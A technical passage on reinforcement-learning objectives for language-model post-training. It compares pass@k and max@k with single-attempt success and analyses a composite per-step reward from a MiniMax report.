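If users can make k attempts and check each one, a designer may want to maximise pass@k, the chance that at least one succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Its slope, k(1 − p)^(k−1), gives hard questions far more weight. With k = 8, a question with a 1% success rate gets about 120 times the weight of one with a 50% rate.

*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) uses this to explain why training for pass@k can make single attempts worse. On any one question, improving one objective also improves the other. They conflict only when an update that helps hard questions harms easier ones, which can happen because the model uses the same parameters for all questions. For example, suppose training raises the success rate on a hard question from 10% to 20% but lowers it on an easy one from 80% to 60%. The average chance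 of success in one attempt falls from 45% to 40%, while the average chance of at least one success in four attempts rises from 67% to 78%.

As with the standard deviation, independence fails across questions if the agent tosses a new coin before each attempt to choose between two policies. It holds if one toss chooses the policy for all k attempts, because the chance of success is then the average of the two policies' chances. Pass@k is therefore an ordinary expected reward for someone who will actually make k attempts, whereas the arcsine has no such interpretation.

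When scores are graded, the corresponding objective is max@k, the expected best score among k answers. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an unbiased estimate of it from n answers by averaging the best score over every possible group of k. For scores of 0, 0, 4 and 10 and k = 2, the best scores of the six pairs average 6.33.

Max@k changes preferences within a single question. With two attempts, a sure score of 5.1 and a 30% chance of 10 are equally good because both have an expected best score of 5.1. If each attempt also independently has a 50% chance of scoring 0 whatever the agent does, the first option is worth 3.8 and the second 2.8, which violates independence. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds the same division between right-or-wrong and graded scores. Training for pass@k is equivalent to training for single attempts with a different strength of regularisation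 for each question. This equivalence does not hold for max@k, because the strength would also have to depend on the score of each answer.

*Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the k attempts as one decision process and allows policies that depend on the history. The best next action can depend on the rewards already collected, because an attempt counts only if its total reward is higher than the others'.

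The table shows which operations can change the ranking of policies.

| Operation | One question, right or wrong | One question, graded scores | Several questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting a baseline that ignores the action | no | no | no |
| Dividing by answer length | yes | yes | yes |
| Dividing by the group's standard deviation | no | yes, in small groups | yes |
| Training for the best of k attempts | no | yes | yes |

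### A composite reward that stays a sum

Industrial training can still use an ordinary sum. In its report on the M2 series of language models for agents, MiniMax (2026) gives the reward at each step as

r = α · process + β · speed + performance

and adds up the rewards from each step onward. The process term penalises mixed languages and badly formed tool calls and rewards well-structured reasoning. The performance term measures success at the task. The speed term falls as the attempt's total running time rises relative to a reference time. It encourages agents to run tools in parallel, which a penalty per turn would not do directly.

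Adding several kinds of reward at each step preserves separability, since their weighted sum is also a reward. The weights determine how much of one reward offsets a loss in another, so enough tidy tool calls can make up for a failed task unless α is small. PURE was meant to prevent this kind of compensation, but here it depends on a weight that the designer controls.

The speed term depends on the whole attempt. If the agent received it at every step, it would receive it more often in longer attempts, so it makes sense to give it once, at the end. The state must then include the time already used, unless the term decreases linearly with time.

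MiniMax's formula for the return includes a discount factor, but its formula for the advantage, which subtracts a baseline from the summed rewards, omits it, so the two agree only at γ = 1. MiniMax also describes the baseline as computed over the same attempt. If that meant the average return within the attempt, an agent with a single final reward would learn nothing, because every step would have the same return and subtracting the baseline would leave zero. A baseline computed from other attempts at the same task would avoid this without changing the objective.
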